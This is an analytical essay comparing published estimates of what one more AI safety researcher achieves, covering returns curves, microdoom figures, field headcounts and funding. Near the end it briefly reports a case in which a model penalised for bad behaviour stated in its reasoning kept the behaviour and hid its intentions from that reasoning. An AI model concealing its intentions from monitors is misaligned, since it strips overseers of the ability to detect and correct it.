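80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates make sense where data exist, as they do for many health programmes, but it designed the framework for areas that lack data, such as political advocacy and original research. A defender of the framework gave the example of AI safety, where people have little idea what $1,000 would achieve but may be able to guess how good a solution would be, what doubling the field would do and how much it spends now. Another commenter saw no real difference between the two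 approaches, because guessing the effect of a 10% increase requires the same knowledge as guessing the effect of a given sum. Splitting up the question at least makes each guess easier to criticise, but it adds no information about the returns curve.

Some critics would keep a simpler version, in which people first compare scale with neglectedness and then consider everything else that affects how easy progress is. This makes the result depend even more on how people define a problem. Someone could call helping one poor person who receives no aid a separate cause, which would then be infinitely neglected, even though helping that person does no more good than helping that person's neighbour. To guard against this, 80,000 Hours tells people to score scale and neglectedness for the same problem, and it assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

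A budget can be a poor measure of how much work goes into solving a problem. Some environmentalists campaign for nuclear power as a response to climate change and others campaign against it. If their efforts cancel out, the field looks more crowded but is no closer to a solution.

A problem's funding and staff can also get different neglectedness scores. 80,000 Hours tells people to use the lower score, and gives the example of a problem with 1,000 staff and $10 billion a year. It scores this problem 4, but its own table gives 4 for $1 billion and 2 for $10 billion, a tenfold difference in neglectedness. The table gives 6 for 1,000 staff, so someone deciding whether to join could reach answers that differ by a factor of 100, depending on whether they used staff or funding.

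A commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested combining the two inputs, so that

effective resources = √funding × √talent

Quadrupling the funding or the talent then doubles effective resources. The commenter hoped that this would capture cases in which new money makes an extra worker more valuable. With logarithmic returns it does not, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln(effective resources) = ½ ln(funding) + ½ ln(talent)

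The value of one more worker now depends only on the number of workers. A rich field would therefore be just as attractive to a job-seeker as a poor one with the same number of workers, and the $10 billion in 80,000 Hours' example should not affect a job-seeker's neglectedness score. New money would raise the value of the next worker only if returns to effective resources diminished more slowly than logarithmically.

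## Estimates of what one more AI safety worker achieves

Estimating what one more person would achieve in AI safety requires numbers for the size of the risk, the share of it that a doubling of effort would remove, and the amount of work that other people do. Several people have published such estimates since 2015. One estimated 49 microdooms per career, while another used almost the same returns curve and got about 0.04. Nearly all of that gap comes from the different inputs they used.

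### The calculator of 2015

The Global Priorities Project's calculator began with a conversation between Cotton-Barratt and a colleague who had no good way to estimate the chance that joining the field would prevent a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt supplied the method and most of the reasoning, and the colleague helped with the programming.

The user's figure for total risk should allow for all the safety work that people will do, and the field's eventual size is its size when someone builds the dangerous systems. With logarithmic returns, these two numbers and the share of the bad scenarios that a doubling would avert give

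chance that one more career averts a catastrophe = risk × share averted by a doubling × 1.44 / eventual size

(The 1.44 is one over the natural logarithm of 2.) Suppose a user enters a 10% risk, a 10% share and an eventual size of 10,000 people:

0.1 × 0.1 × 1.44 / 10,000 = 0.00000144

This is 1.44 microdooms, or about one chance in 700,000.

Cotton-Barratt and his colleague offered 1 in 10 billion as a benchmark for judging whether such a number is large. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so someone whose estimate is much lower than the benchmark can probably find a better use for their share of that influence.

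The benchmark is very easy to beat. The example exceeds it by a factor of 14,400, and would fall short only if doubling the field averted less than 0.0007% of the bad scenarios. Other careers may beat the benchmark too, so it can be used to rule out AI safety but not to show that AI safety is the best choice. A graduate with several good options probably also has more than an equal share of influence.

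One forum user complained that the calculator replaced one confusing question with two. The colleague replied that the new questions were still hard, but that a reasonable range for them was much easier to judge. Another user objected that people who join now will contribute more than those who join near the end. The reply was that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a field that gains people now will probably also be larger later. The calculator also ignores work that researchers can only do in sequence, and the influence of early researchers on the field's direction. Its makers expected the answer to be right to within a few orders of magnitude.

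### The microdooms model

The microdooms post of 2023 starts with 350 people working on AI safety and an "ideal" workforce of 100,000, which would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. It assumes that the total risk is above 20%. With a logarithmic curve between zero and the ideal size,

risk averted by *n* people = 0.2 × ln(*n*) / ln(100,000)

and one more person averts very nearly 0.2 / (*n* × ln(100,000)). At 350 people this is 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or 49.6 microdooms, which the post gives as 49.

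| People in the field | Risk averted so far (percentage points) | Value of one more person (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 | 49.6 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.17 |

On this curve, the first 350 people have already averted about half of the 20 points, and the other 99,650 would avert the rest. This is a very strong claim about a field that had no agreed solution to its main problem. It is also hard to reconcile with the post's definition of the ideal workforce as one that would reduce risk by much more than the current workforce does, since the curve implies a reduction not quite twice as large.

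The cause is the start of the curve, where the logarithm is least reliable. Going from one person to two averts 1.2 percentage points, as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. Someone who thinks that the first 350 people have achieved almost nothing, but that 100,000 would still avert 20 points, should start the curve at 350, which means one more person averts 101 microdooms. The size of the ideal workforce matters less, since raising it to 10 million while keeping the 20 points lowers the original figure only to 35 microdooms.

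To account for differences between workers, the post's second version assumes that the current 350 people avert 10 percentage points of risk in total and that a tenth of them account for 90% of it. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts only 269.

These values are averages of what the existing workers achieve. On the logarithmic curve, the average value of the first 350 people is 291 microdooms, about six times the marginal value. If the same ratio applies here, a newcomer of median ability averts about five microdooms instead of 31.

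The third version assumes constant returns. If growth from 350 people to 10,000 averts 10 percentage points of risk, each added person averts about 10 microdooms. This differs from the logarithmic version's estimate by a factor of five, but the two versions also assume different totals. A logarithmic curve through the same two endpoints as the straight line gives 85 microdooms for the next person, so the shape of the curve alone changes the answer by a factor of eight.

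The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom in every version. But all three versions assume that the field averts 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. In the logarithmic version, the next person averts less than one microdoom if 100,000 people would together avert less than 0.4 points. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% in a forecasting tournament with results published in 2023. Even if 100,000 people eliminated a risk of that size, the next person would avert slightly less than one microdoom.

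One microdoom corresponds to 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000, so a microdoom is worth about $40 million in donations. The 49.6 microdooms are therefore worth about $2 billion.

### Taylor's estimate and Hazem's calculator

Taylor wanted to know how far opinions about AI would have to change before a career in AI safety stopped looking worthwhile. The 2022 estimate therefore has several columns, with assumptions ranging from very sceptical to less sceptical. Taylor's own very tentative guesses were a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 50.

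The work looks poor only in the most sceptical column, which is for someone who believes that the field will have plenty of staff, that it is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway. The results in the other columns are enormous, mainly because they include people who might live in the far future. A commenter pointed out that counting those people also raises the value of many other careers, such as work on pandemics. Taylor agreed, and said the estimate was meant for comparison with an ordinary academic career.

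After the objection that the estimate used averages, Taylor added a correction. It assumes that each researcher's contribution falls exponentially as the field grows, at a rate set by the user's answer to a question about halving the field. This is not a logarithmic curve. Suppose again that 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster and 500 would have had 8%. The two curves then give these results:

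| | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from researcher 1,001 | 0.0029 points | 0.0018 points |
| Gain from the next 1,000 researchers | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |

The commenter's own suggestion, that each doubling cuts the remaining risk by 5 to 10%, is closer to the logarithm. The commenter expected it to give results similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller.

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to earn money to donate. Hazem's 2026 calculator estimates how much someone would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as a career in AI safety research.

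| Input | Default | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Wrongly credited to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Cut in remaining risk per doubling of cumulative effort | 5% | The comment on Taylor's estimate |
| Working years before AGI | 3.6 | A forecast wrongly dated to January 2026 |
| Contribution to the field | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | Headcounts and data on the output of Norwegian academics |
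| Share of the contribution that nobody else would have made | 30% | Hazem's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth figures, forecasts of other risks and Hazem's judgement |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell |

A 5% cut per doubling means that raising cumulative effort by a small percentage lowers the remaining risk by 0.074 times that percentage. The inputs therefore give

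0.0075 × 0.074 × (1.7 / 15,000) × 0.3 = 0.000000019

or 0.019 microdooms. With 90 billion people at stake, this saves about 1,700 lives, worth $6.8 million. Hazem reports $13.6 million, twice as much, so the calculator probably includes a step that the post does not describe.

Hazem then lowers the value of the donations. If AGI arrives soon and goes well, it may solve global poverty anyway, and if it goes badly, the children whom donors saved will die young. A donation keeps about 74% of its value on average, so the donor would have to give $18.4 million to match the career, or $5.1 million a year over 3.6 years.

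In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group had estimated the risk at 25% in 2022. The AGI forecast that Hazem had used dated from January 2023. Hazem no longer knew where the 0.75% had come from, and suspected that it had been added by mistake while an AI model was searching for sources. With a 25% risk and everything else unchanged, the career would match about $170 million a year. The member thought the other inputs looked about right and that the correction made AI safety look better. Although no forecaster gave the 0.75% figure, a sceptic could still reasonably use it, because it lies between the 0.38% that superforecasters gave and the 3% that domain experts gave in the same tournament.

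The cut per doubling is also uncertain. In a comment, Hazem described it as a 7% cut per doubling of staff. Using 7% instead of 5% raises the result by about 40%, but counting doublings of staff instead of cumulative effort makes a much larger difference, because an average researcher's year is one part in 1,100 of the staff and one part in 15,000 of the researcher-years, a gap of almost 14-fold. Hazem also reports that a 3% cut lowers the result to $1 million a year, although a proportional change would give about $3 million.

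Hazem's published result corresponds to 0.038 microdooms, about 1/1,300 of the 2023 model's 49.6. Each doubling averts 1.2 percentage points of risk in the 2023 model and 0.0375 points in Hazem's. The newcomer supplies 1/350 of the field's effort in the 2023 model and about 1/8,800 in Hazem's, and Hazem then subtracts 70% for work that others would have done anyway. If Hazem had used 25% for the risk, a doubling would have averted 1.25 points, close to the 2023 figure, and the 2023 model's result would have been about 40 times Hazem's.

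### Models without logarithmic returns

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly donors should spend their money. In their model, donors buy research and influence over AI developers. The amount of research added each year rises with that year's spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling the spending yields 23% more research. Research and influence together determine how well prepared people are for AGI. As preparedness increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end.

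They calculated how the chance of success changes with the donors' starting budget, which they put at $4 billion. The chances are weighted by when AGI might arrive and discounted for other catastrophes:

| Tenfold increase in the budget | Added chance of success | Added chance per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million to $40 million | 1.2 points | 343 microdooms |
| $40 million to $400 million | 4.8 points | 133 microdooms |
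| $400 million to $4 billion | 22.5 points | 63 microdooms |
| $4 billion to $40 billion | 35.1 points | 10 microdooms |

Under logarithmic returns, every row would add the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, and the value of an extra dollar would fall tenfold from one row to the next. Here it falls by a factor of between two and seven, so crowding reduces the value of an extra dollar much less than logarithmic returns imply. Adding 10% to the $4 billion raises the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, or nearly 40 microdooms per $1 million.

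In 2016 Michael Dickens built a spreadsheet to compare AI safety with animal advocacy and global poverty. It uses a wide, hump-shaped distribution for the amount of work needed to prevent a disaster, much as Cotton-Barratt did for problems of unknown difficulty. Near the middle of this distribution, expected returns are close to logarithmic. Dickens then moved each estimate towards a prior (what one would expect of a typical intervention before looking at it), with the largest adjustments for the least certain estimates. After this adjustment, the spreadsheet rated AI safety 10,000 times as good as the direct effects of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and animal advocacy 20,000 times as good, although animal advocacy's raw estimate had been a hundredth of AI safety's.

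*The impact you might have working on AI safety*, a calculator, models a race between AGI and a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If AGI arrives first, there is some chance of a catastrophe. Users enter when they expect AGI and the solution to arrive, how much their organisation matters and how much they would help it. Suppose a user thinks each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, and that AGI without a solution would certainly be fatal. Bringing the solution forward by a day then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/(365 × 50), or 55 microdooms, and an hour lowers it by about two. The user has to know how much time they would save, which is close to the question they wanted the calculator to answer. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, the developer's post announcing the calculator,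 also calls the assumption that AGI and safety progress independently "vastly inaccurate", since advanced AI could speed up safety research.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* takes the simplest approach, dividing a guess at the field's total effect by the number of researchers, without a returns curve. In the low estimate, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%, and each saves about one life per year of work. In the middle estimate, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%, and each saves a life every five minutes. The middle result is about 25,000 times the low one, and the different guesses about the field's total effect account for a factor of 250. Both results are averages across all researchers, so they overstate what one more researcher would achieve if returns diminish.

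| Estimate | Returns to effort | Result | Input that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project, 2015 | Logarithmic | 1.4 microdooms in the example | Share of bad scenarios averted by a doubling |
| Dickens, 2016 | Roughly logarithmic in the middle range | 10,000 times the direct effects of cash transfers | How uncertain the estimate is |
| Taylor, 2022 | Average, later exponential decay | Very high in all but the most sceptical column | Number of future people |
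| Cook and Corlouer | Power law and S-shaped curve | Nearly 40 microdooms per $1 million | Difficulty of making AGI safe |
| Microdooms post, 2023 | Logarithmic | 49 microdooms | Total risk averted and current headcount |
| *The impact you might have working on AI safety* | Set by the user's claimed speed-up | 55 microdooms per day saved in the example | Time saved |
| Hazem, 2026 | Slightly steeper than logarithmic | $5.1 million a year | Chance of catastrophe |
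| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | Average | One life per year to one per five minutes | The field's total effect on risk |

### Where the gain per doubling came from

None of these people derived the gain per doubling from data on research productivity. Users enter it themselves in the 2015 calculator. Cotton-Barratt took the method from his report on allocating effort over time, which justifies the logarithm on the grounds that people have very little idea how difficult the problem is. In the microdooms post, the 1.2 points per doubling follow from the assumed 20 points and 100,000 people. Taylor's rate of decline comes from the user's guess about halving the field, and Hazem's 5% comes from a comment that gave the figure only as a hypothetical.

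The Global Priorities Project proposed a larger model with better-founded inputs. It planned to use existing forecasts of AGI, ask experts, and study how well people had predicted which preparations for a coming problem would be useful. The proposal's abstract allows for diminishing returns but includes no plan to measure them.

Hazem used one set of data on research output, a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of academics produced about 15% of the work. Hazem used it to set a new graduate's output at 0.3 times the average for the first two years. The study measures differences between researchers, so it cannot show what happens when a field doubles in size.

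Cook and Corlouer came closest to building a model that could use productivity data. Cook chose the inputs, spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He set the exponent at 0.3, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6. He suggested looking at citations, researchers' output or votes on Alignment Forum posts for this figure, but used none of them.

A separate exponent in their model determines whether past research makes new research easier or harder. It plays the same role as 1 − β in the formula that fits the findings of Bloom and his co-authors. Cook set it to zero (a β of 1), with a 90% interval of −1.5 to 1 (a β between 2.5 and 0). The β values for chips (0.2) and listed firms (1.1) fall inside that interval. The value for the American economy (3.4 in the 2017 working paper and 3.1 in the published study) falls outside it, and those for soybeans, wheat and corn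 are much further outside. β depends on the units used to measure progress, so these figures don't prove Cook wrong. But someone who believed that safety research resembles crop research would have to choose a value that Cook considered very unlikely.

### Multiplying guesses

Karnofsky argued in 2011, while at GiveWell, that donors should not take estimates of expected value literally even when they are unbiased. A commenter on the microdooms post used this argument to dispute the claim that GiveWell would recommend only AI safety organisations if it simply wanted to save the most lives. GiveWell's estimates for health charities are uncertain even though researchers can check them against measured deaths and correct mistakes, which they cannot do with estimates for AI safety.

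People who know the subject well also disagree widely about the inputs. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for early and late AGI using his colleagues' median answers. Multiplying their lowest answers together instead makes work on early AGI 0.12 times as valuable as work on late AGI, while multiplying their highest makes it 153 times as valuable. Perhaps no single colleague held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's answers with another's could reverse the conclusion.

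Dickens's spreadsheet is a direct response to Karnofsky's problem. Suppose the prior is uncertain by half an order of magnitude and a new estimate by 1.7 orders of magnitude, as Dickens's estimate for AI safety was. If the new estimate is a million times the prior, the adjusted central estimate is only three times the prior. Reducing the new estimate's uncertainty to one order of magnitude raises this to 16 times. But the prior is a judgement, and Dickens found that making it much wider would have put AI safety ahead of animal advocacy.

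Taylor and Hazem instead used sceptical inputs to see whether AI safety still looked good. This is sensible for inputs that everyone agrees are cautious, such as a 0.38% risk. It works less well for the gain per doubling, since nobody knows what a cautious value would be. A sceptic who thinks current research will not apply to future systems would enter a value near zero, making the lower bound near zero too.

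Cook varied almost every input at random instead of relying on a best guess. The best constant policy was then to spend 4 to 6% of the money each year, near the bottom of the range his main model recommended. This result helps a funder who needs one policy for many possible futures, but Cook still chose the distributions of the inputs, and every run used the same equations.

### What a microdoom is worth

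A commenter on the 2023 post liked the microdoom because two people could use it to compare projects even if one expected 10²⁰ future people and the other 10⁴⁰. Another replied that the two people would also have to agree on how long the period of high risk will last. Averting a catastrophe this century is worth less if another one is likely to follow.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk therefore tend to weaken the case for reducing it. A simple example shows why. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, each century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth:

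| Risk per century | Expected future centuries | Microdooms averted | Expected centuries gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The pessimist averts 20 times as many microdooms but achieves no more good, because each is worth a twentieth as much. Pessimists can reply that the danger is temporary, so a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced AI will be much safer afterwards. If the risk fell to almost nothing after this century, the 20,000 microdooms would be worth about 20 times as much as the 1,000. But this reply requires a separate forecast about later centuries. Hazem's calculator includes one, a 2% risk per generation of extinction from causes other than AI, which users can change. The 2015 calculator and the microdooms model include no such forecast.

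The objection is weaker if only people alive today count. The microdooms post's figure of $40 million is based on the 8 billion people now living, so it doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries. Most of the 90 billion people in Hazem's estimate have yet to be born.

### Work that could do harm

In the career models, adding a researcher can only lower the risk. A commenter told Hazem that much past safety research had probably done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The commenter also suspected that work on today's models draws people away from work on more advanced ones. Others worried that a busy safety field could give politicians and companies a false sense of security. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy has mentioned a suggestion that concern about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies building the most advanced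 systems. He did not say whether the suggestion was right.

Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that safety work raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. If a doubling has a 90% chance of cutting risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, the expected cut is 8%, so the value of a career falls by only a fifth. Another commenter pointed to a tool from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In its default settings, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and 30% of the projects that do have an effect make things worse. If the harms are as large as the benefits, the expected value is 60% lower than if every effect were good. If the harms are 2.3 times as large, the expected value is about zero.

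Faster AI development has an uncertain effect on the total risk of extinction. GiveWell published a simple model, using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which speeding up advanced AI could easily lower that risk. Other reasonable inputs gave the opposite result. So even a researcher who knew that a project would speed up AI could not be sure that it would do harm.

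The commenter who first raised the problem didn't want Hazem to solve it by adding another input. The commenter thought people should not start a career in AI safety until they can explain why earlier safety work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same. This is useful advice for choosing projects, because a field-wide chance of harm is the same for every researcher. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also predicts that some people's work will do net harm, but reports that everyone disagreed about whose.

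### Unequal researchers

A newcomer's estimate also depends on how their contribution is likely to compare with others'. Taylor argued that people who know nothing about their own ability should assume they will contribute the mean amount, since they are as likely as any other entrant to become an outstanding researcher. This reasoning is correct, but few people may contribute close to the mean. In the 2023 post's unequal version, the top tenth of the workforce averts 9 of the 10 points, or about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 people avert the remaining point, or 32 microdooms each. Someone who learns that they will not be in the top tenth should therefore lower their estimate from the mean of 286 microdooms to 32.

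Many people can learn something about their likely impact before they choose the field. A commenter told Taylor that someone with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has a much higher expected impact than someone without them, and that this difference could matter more than the scale or neglectedness of the problem. Taylor then advised people to review their personal fit before entering the field as well as after.

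The estimates also depend on who would take the job otherwise. Hazem's 30% is a judgement, supported by figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold. Hazem took this as evidence that a new researcher is not fully replaceable, but it could equally mean that each opening attracts more good applicants, which would make a typical newcomer easier to replace. If someone just as good would have filled the job, the newcomer's counterfactual value is zero, whatever the shape of the returns curve.

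## What changes when the field is young and growing

Most of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from fields that were already large when measured. For instance, Gros uses life expectancy and weather forecasting in *Pushing the Complexity Barrier* to argue that science funding brings diminishing returns, "at least in established fields". AI safety had almost no staff until recently and has grown quickly since, so its returns may follow a different curve.

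### Square roots in young fields

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Roland Wagner-Döbler used publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics to compare the number of people working in each discipline with its number of first-rate contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the workforce in the early phases and roughly with its logarithm in the mature phases.

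Suppose a discipline has 10 first-rate contributors when 100 people work in it and 20 when 400 do. When 1,600 people work in it, it will have 40 if the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the field's size, but only 30 if the number grows logarithmically.

This is weak evidence about AI safety. It covers two disciplines, both of which became very successful, and the relation between the number of people working in them and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated so much that one could learn little from a few years of data. Cotton-Barratt, who cited the result, also doubted that the number of first-rate contributors is a good proxy for progress. People who enter a discipline early may be more likely than later entrants to get credit for founding it, even if their work was no better.

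The choice of measure mattered in mathematics. When Wagner-Döbler looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, he found constant or increasing returns. AI safety researchers could similarly publish papers in proportion to their numbers while the ideas that reduce risk come much more slowly.

Cotton-Barratt's own model also becomes unreliable early and late in a field's development. Returns may be higher than his law predicts at first, and lower once few problems remain.

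His spreadsheet has 100 problems, each 1.05 times as hard as the one before. If people solve the easiest first, they spend 1 unit of effort on the first problem and 1.05 on the second. After solving ten, they have spent 12.6 units in total, but the next problem takes only 1.63. The marginal value of effort has fallen by about 39%. Under strictly logarithmic returns, it would have fallen by more than 90%. Returns are close to constant at first because the field starts with many problems of about the same difficulty.

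Cotton-Barratt kept the logarithm for quick answers, partly because it can be used without knowing how far along a field is. For a field as young as AI safety, knowing that could change the answer a lot.

### Counts of people and money

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide to recruiting and training people for the field, says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. Benjamin Hilton made more detailed estimates for the charity. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), he raised his figure from about 300 to about 400, which he presented as a better estimate rather than as growth in the field.

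| Date | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | Researchers on existential risk from AI, as someone in the field at the time remembers it |
| 2017 | A few dozen | People working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI |
| 2018–19 | 37 to 778 | From full-time contributors to one forum to everyone in an online directory |
| 2022 | About 300 (90% interval 100 to 1,500) | People working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI |
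| December 2022 | About 400 (200 to 1,000) | The same group, with better data |
| September 2025 | About 1,100 | Staff of more than 100 organisations, 600 of them in technical work |
| Recent, 80,000 Hours | About 1,000 | People working on alignment and control |
| Recent, 80,000 Hours | A few thousand | People focused on the most important challenges from AI |

The two recent 80,000 Hours figures do not conflict, because alignment and control are only part of the work on AI's most important challenges. Part of the difference between the few thousand and the 300 from 2022 comes from this change in definition rather than growth.

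Hilton defined the workforce strictly, leaving out people still in training, engineers whose systems are useful to safety researchers but have another main purpose, and people who reduce the risk only indirectly, for example by making war between great powers less likely. When discussing his 2022 figure, he said he would not count the time he had spent writing about AI risk for 80,000 Hours. He later estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. Including them would triple the workforce and, under logarithmic returns, cut the value of the next person to a third.

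Hilton reached 400 by taking the geometric mean of three estimates. Two relied on lists of organisations and came to about 350 people each, although one included almost twice as many governance staff as the other. The third allowed for relevant work throughout universities and came to 680. He spent about two days on the calculation and thought more time would not help, since the field was highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400.

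The September 2025 survey relied on organisations' websites and published work, and people at those organisations reported errors in both directions. One said a university centre listed with 10 people had about 18 in technical safety. Another thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people at a different centre worked on risks from the most advanced AI. The survey also missed people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves that way.

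The estimate of 1,100 people is probably too low if the field is defined broadly. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would be BlueDot alumni. It is more likely that the alumni figure covers a wider range of jobs than the 1,100 estimate does.

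The field's growth rate is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours describes roughly thirtyfold growth over eight years, or about 53% a year. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that collects other people's data, gives annual growth since 2020 as 21% for technical staff and 30% for everyone else. At those rates, a field grows only five- to eightfold in eight years. The estimates cover different periods and use different methods. The lower rates come from the September 2025 survey, which assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff every year since it was founded. This exaggerates the size of the field in earlier years and makes growth look slower.

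Measuring cumulative effort requires knowing the growth rate. A field that has always grown by 21% a year has done about five times as much work in total as its present staff do in a year. At 53%, the multiple is a little over two. With 1,100 staff, cumulative effort is therefore about 5,800 person-years at the lower growth rate or about 2,600 at the higher one, and the value of one more person-year differs by the same factor.

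The figures for spending are even harder to compare. Hilton wrote in 2022 that about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. An older 80,000 Hours profile gave a higher figure, about $100 million a year. *Field Building Analysis* repeats another source's estimate of $110 million to $130 million for 2024, but this covers only philanthropic money, not safety spending by AI companies and governments. Spending may have grown a lot since 2015, but we can't tell by how much from these three figures.

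### Replacing the logarithm

The microdooms model assumes that 100,000 workers would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. If progress instead grows with the square root of the workforce and reaches the same 20 points, then

risk averted by *n* people = 0.2 × √(*n* / 100,000)

value of one more person = 0.1 / √(100,000 × *n*)

Wagner-Döbler found a square-root relationship only in the early phases, so the table also includes a mixed curve. This curve follows a square root up to 1,000 workers and a logarithm after that, with no jump in marginal value at the switch. The switch at 1,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows when AI safety will count as mature.

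| Workers | Logarithmic: microdooms averted by the next person | Square root | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 579 | 58 | 175 |
| 350 | 50 | 17 | 51 |
| 1,100 | 16 | 9.5 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The choice of curve mattered most when the field was smallest. With 30 workers, the next person is ten times as valuable under the logarithm as under the square root. But the logarithm also implies that those 30 people had already averted 5.9 percentage points of risk, which is hard to believe. The figure is 0.35 points under the square root and about one point under the mixed curve.

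An adviser in 2023 who used the logarithm would have told a newcomer to expect about 50 microdooms. That estimate was three times too high if the square root holds all the way to 100,000 workers, but almost exactly right if the mixed curve is correct. Even in the second case, the logarithm still greatly overstates what the first 350 people had achieved.

An adviser who repeats the figure of 50 today is probably overstating a newcomer's value under any of these curves, by a factor of five to nine if the field has 3,000 people and two to five if it has 1,100. If the field reaches 10,000 people, the logarithm will give the lowest estimate of the three, and an adviser who still uses it could turn people away too early.

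These differences are too small to change how AI safety ranks against most other problems. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by a factor of about 100. A threefold error could still mislead someone choosing between a job in AI safety and another job that looks about half as good, or that suits them much better.

An accurate count of the field also matters less under the square root. If one person counts 1,000 workers and another 3,000, their estimates of marginal value differ threefold under the logarithm but only 1.7-fold under the square root. The average worker's contribution is also a better guide to what the next worker would add. Under the square root, the next worker adds half the average, whatever the size of the field, compared with about a sixth under the logarithm in a field of 350.

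### How the endpoint affects the comparison

The logarithm and the square root agree at about 3,000 workers only because both curves reach 20 points at 100,000. If *N* workers are needed to reach the total, the two curves give the same marginal value at

*n* = 4*N* / (ln *N*)²

This crossing point doesn't depend on the size of the total. If 100,000 people averted only two points instead of 20, every value in the table would be a tenth as large, but the curves would still cross at 3,000.

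The value of the next person depends heavily on how many people the job needs. A reader told Hilton that 80,000 Hours' profile didn't make clear whether the field should grow from 400 people to 500 or to 500,000. Stephen McAleese, who had made one of the three estimates that Hilton combined, replied in 2025 that a few thousand seemed a minimum, judging by similar problems in the past. If 5,000 people could achieve the full 20 points, the next person would be worth the same under both curves in a field of about 280. In a field of 1,100, the next person would avert 43 microdooms under the square root and 21 under the logarithm. If the job needs a million people, the curves cross at about 21,000, and the logarithm gives the higher value in any smaller field.

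People can avoid guessing a distant endpoint by estimating the effect of the next doubling. Suppose that growth from 1,000 to 2,000 people would avert one percentage point of risk. The next person would then avert 14 microdooms under the logarithmic curve and 12 under the square-root curve, so the choice of curve hardly affects advice given now. It matters much more at 10,000 people, when the values are 1.4 and 3.8, because each doubling under the square-root curve averts 41% more than the last.

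This also explains how Cotton-Barratt could expect higher returns early in a field even though the square root often gives a newcomer a lower value in the table. If both curves start with the same progress and marginal value, the square root rises faster as people join, so it has to start lower if both are to end at the same total.

### What could make returns steeper or flatter

Many problems in AI safety are still open, which should slow the decline in marginal value. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists about twenty lines of work, ranging from debates between two AI systems, which help a person judge their answers, to laws that make developers liable for harm. People in a new field also know little about which problems are easy, so they tend to work on many at once. In Cotton-Barratt's model, this makes returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

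But a long list of topics does not show that any of them is easy. OpenAI tried penalising a model for bad behaviour that it described in its written reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, the behaviour continued, but the model got better at keeping its intentions out of the reasoning. Early solutions may also stop being useful if the most dangerous systems work differently from today's. 80,000 Hours replies that an experienced research community would still help when those systems arrive. If so, part of the value of early work lies in training researchers, which a count of solved problems would not include.

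Returns can diminish more steeply in a young field because its founders influence what everyone after them works on. If a founder's choice of topic makes 100 later researchers 5% more useful, the founder adds the equivalent of five careers, which the 1,000th researcher is unlikely to match. A bad choice of topic can waste a similar amount of other people's work.

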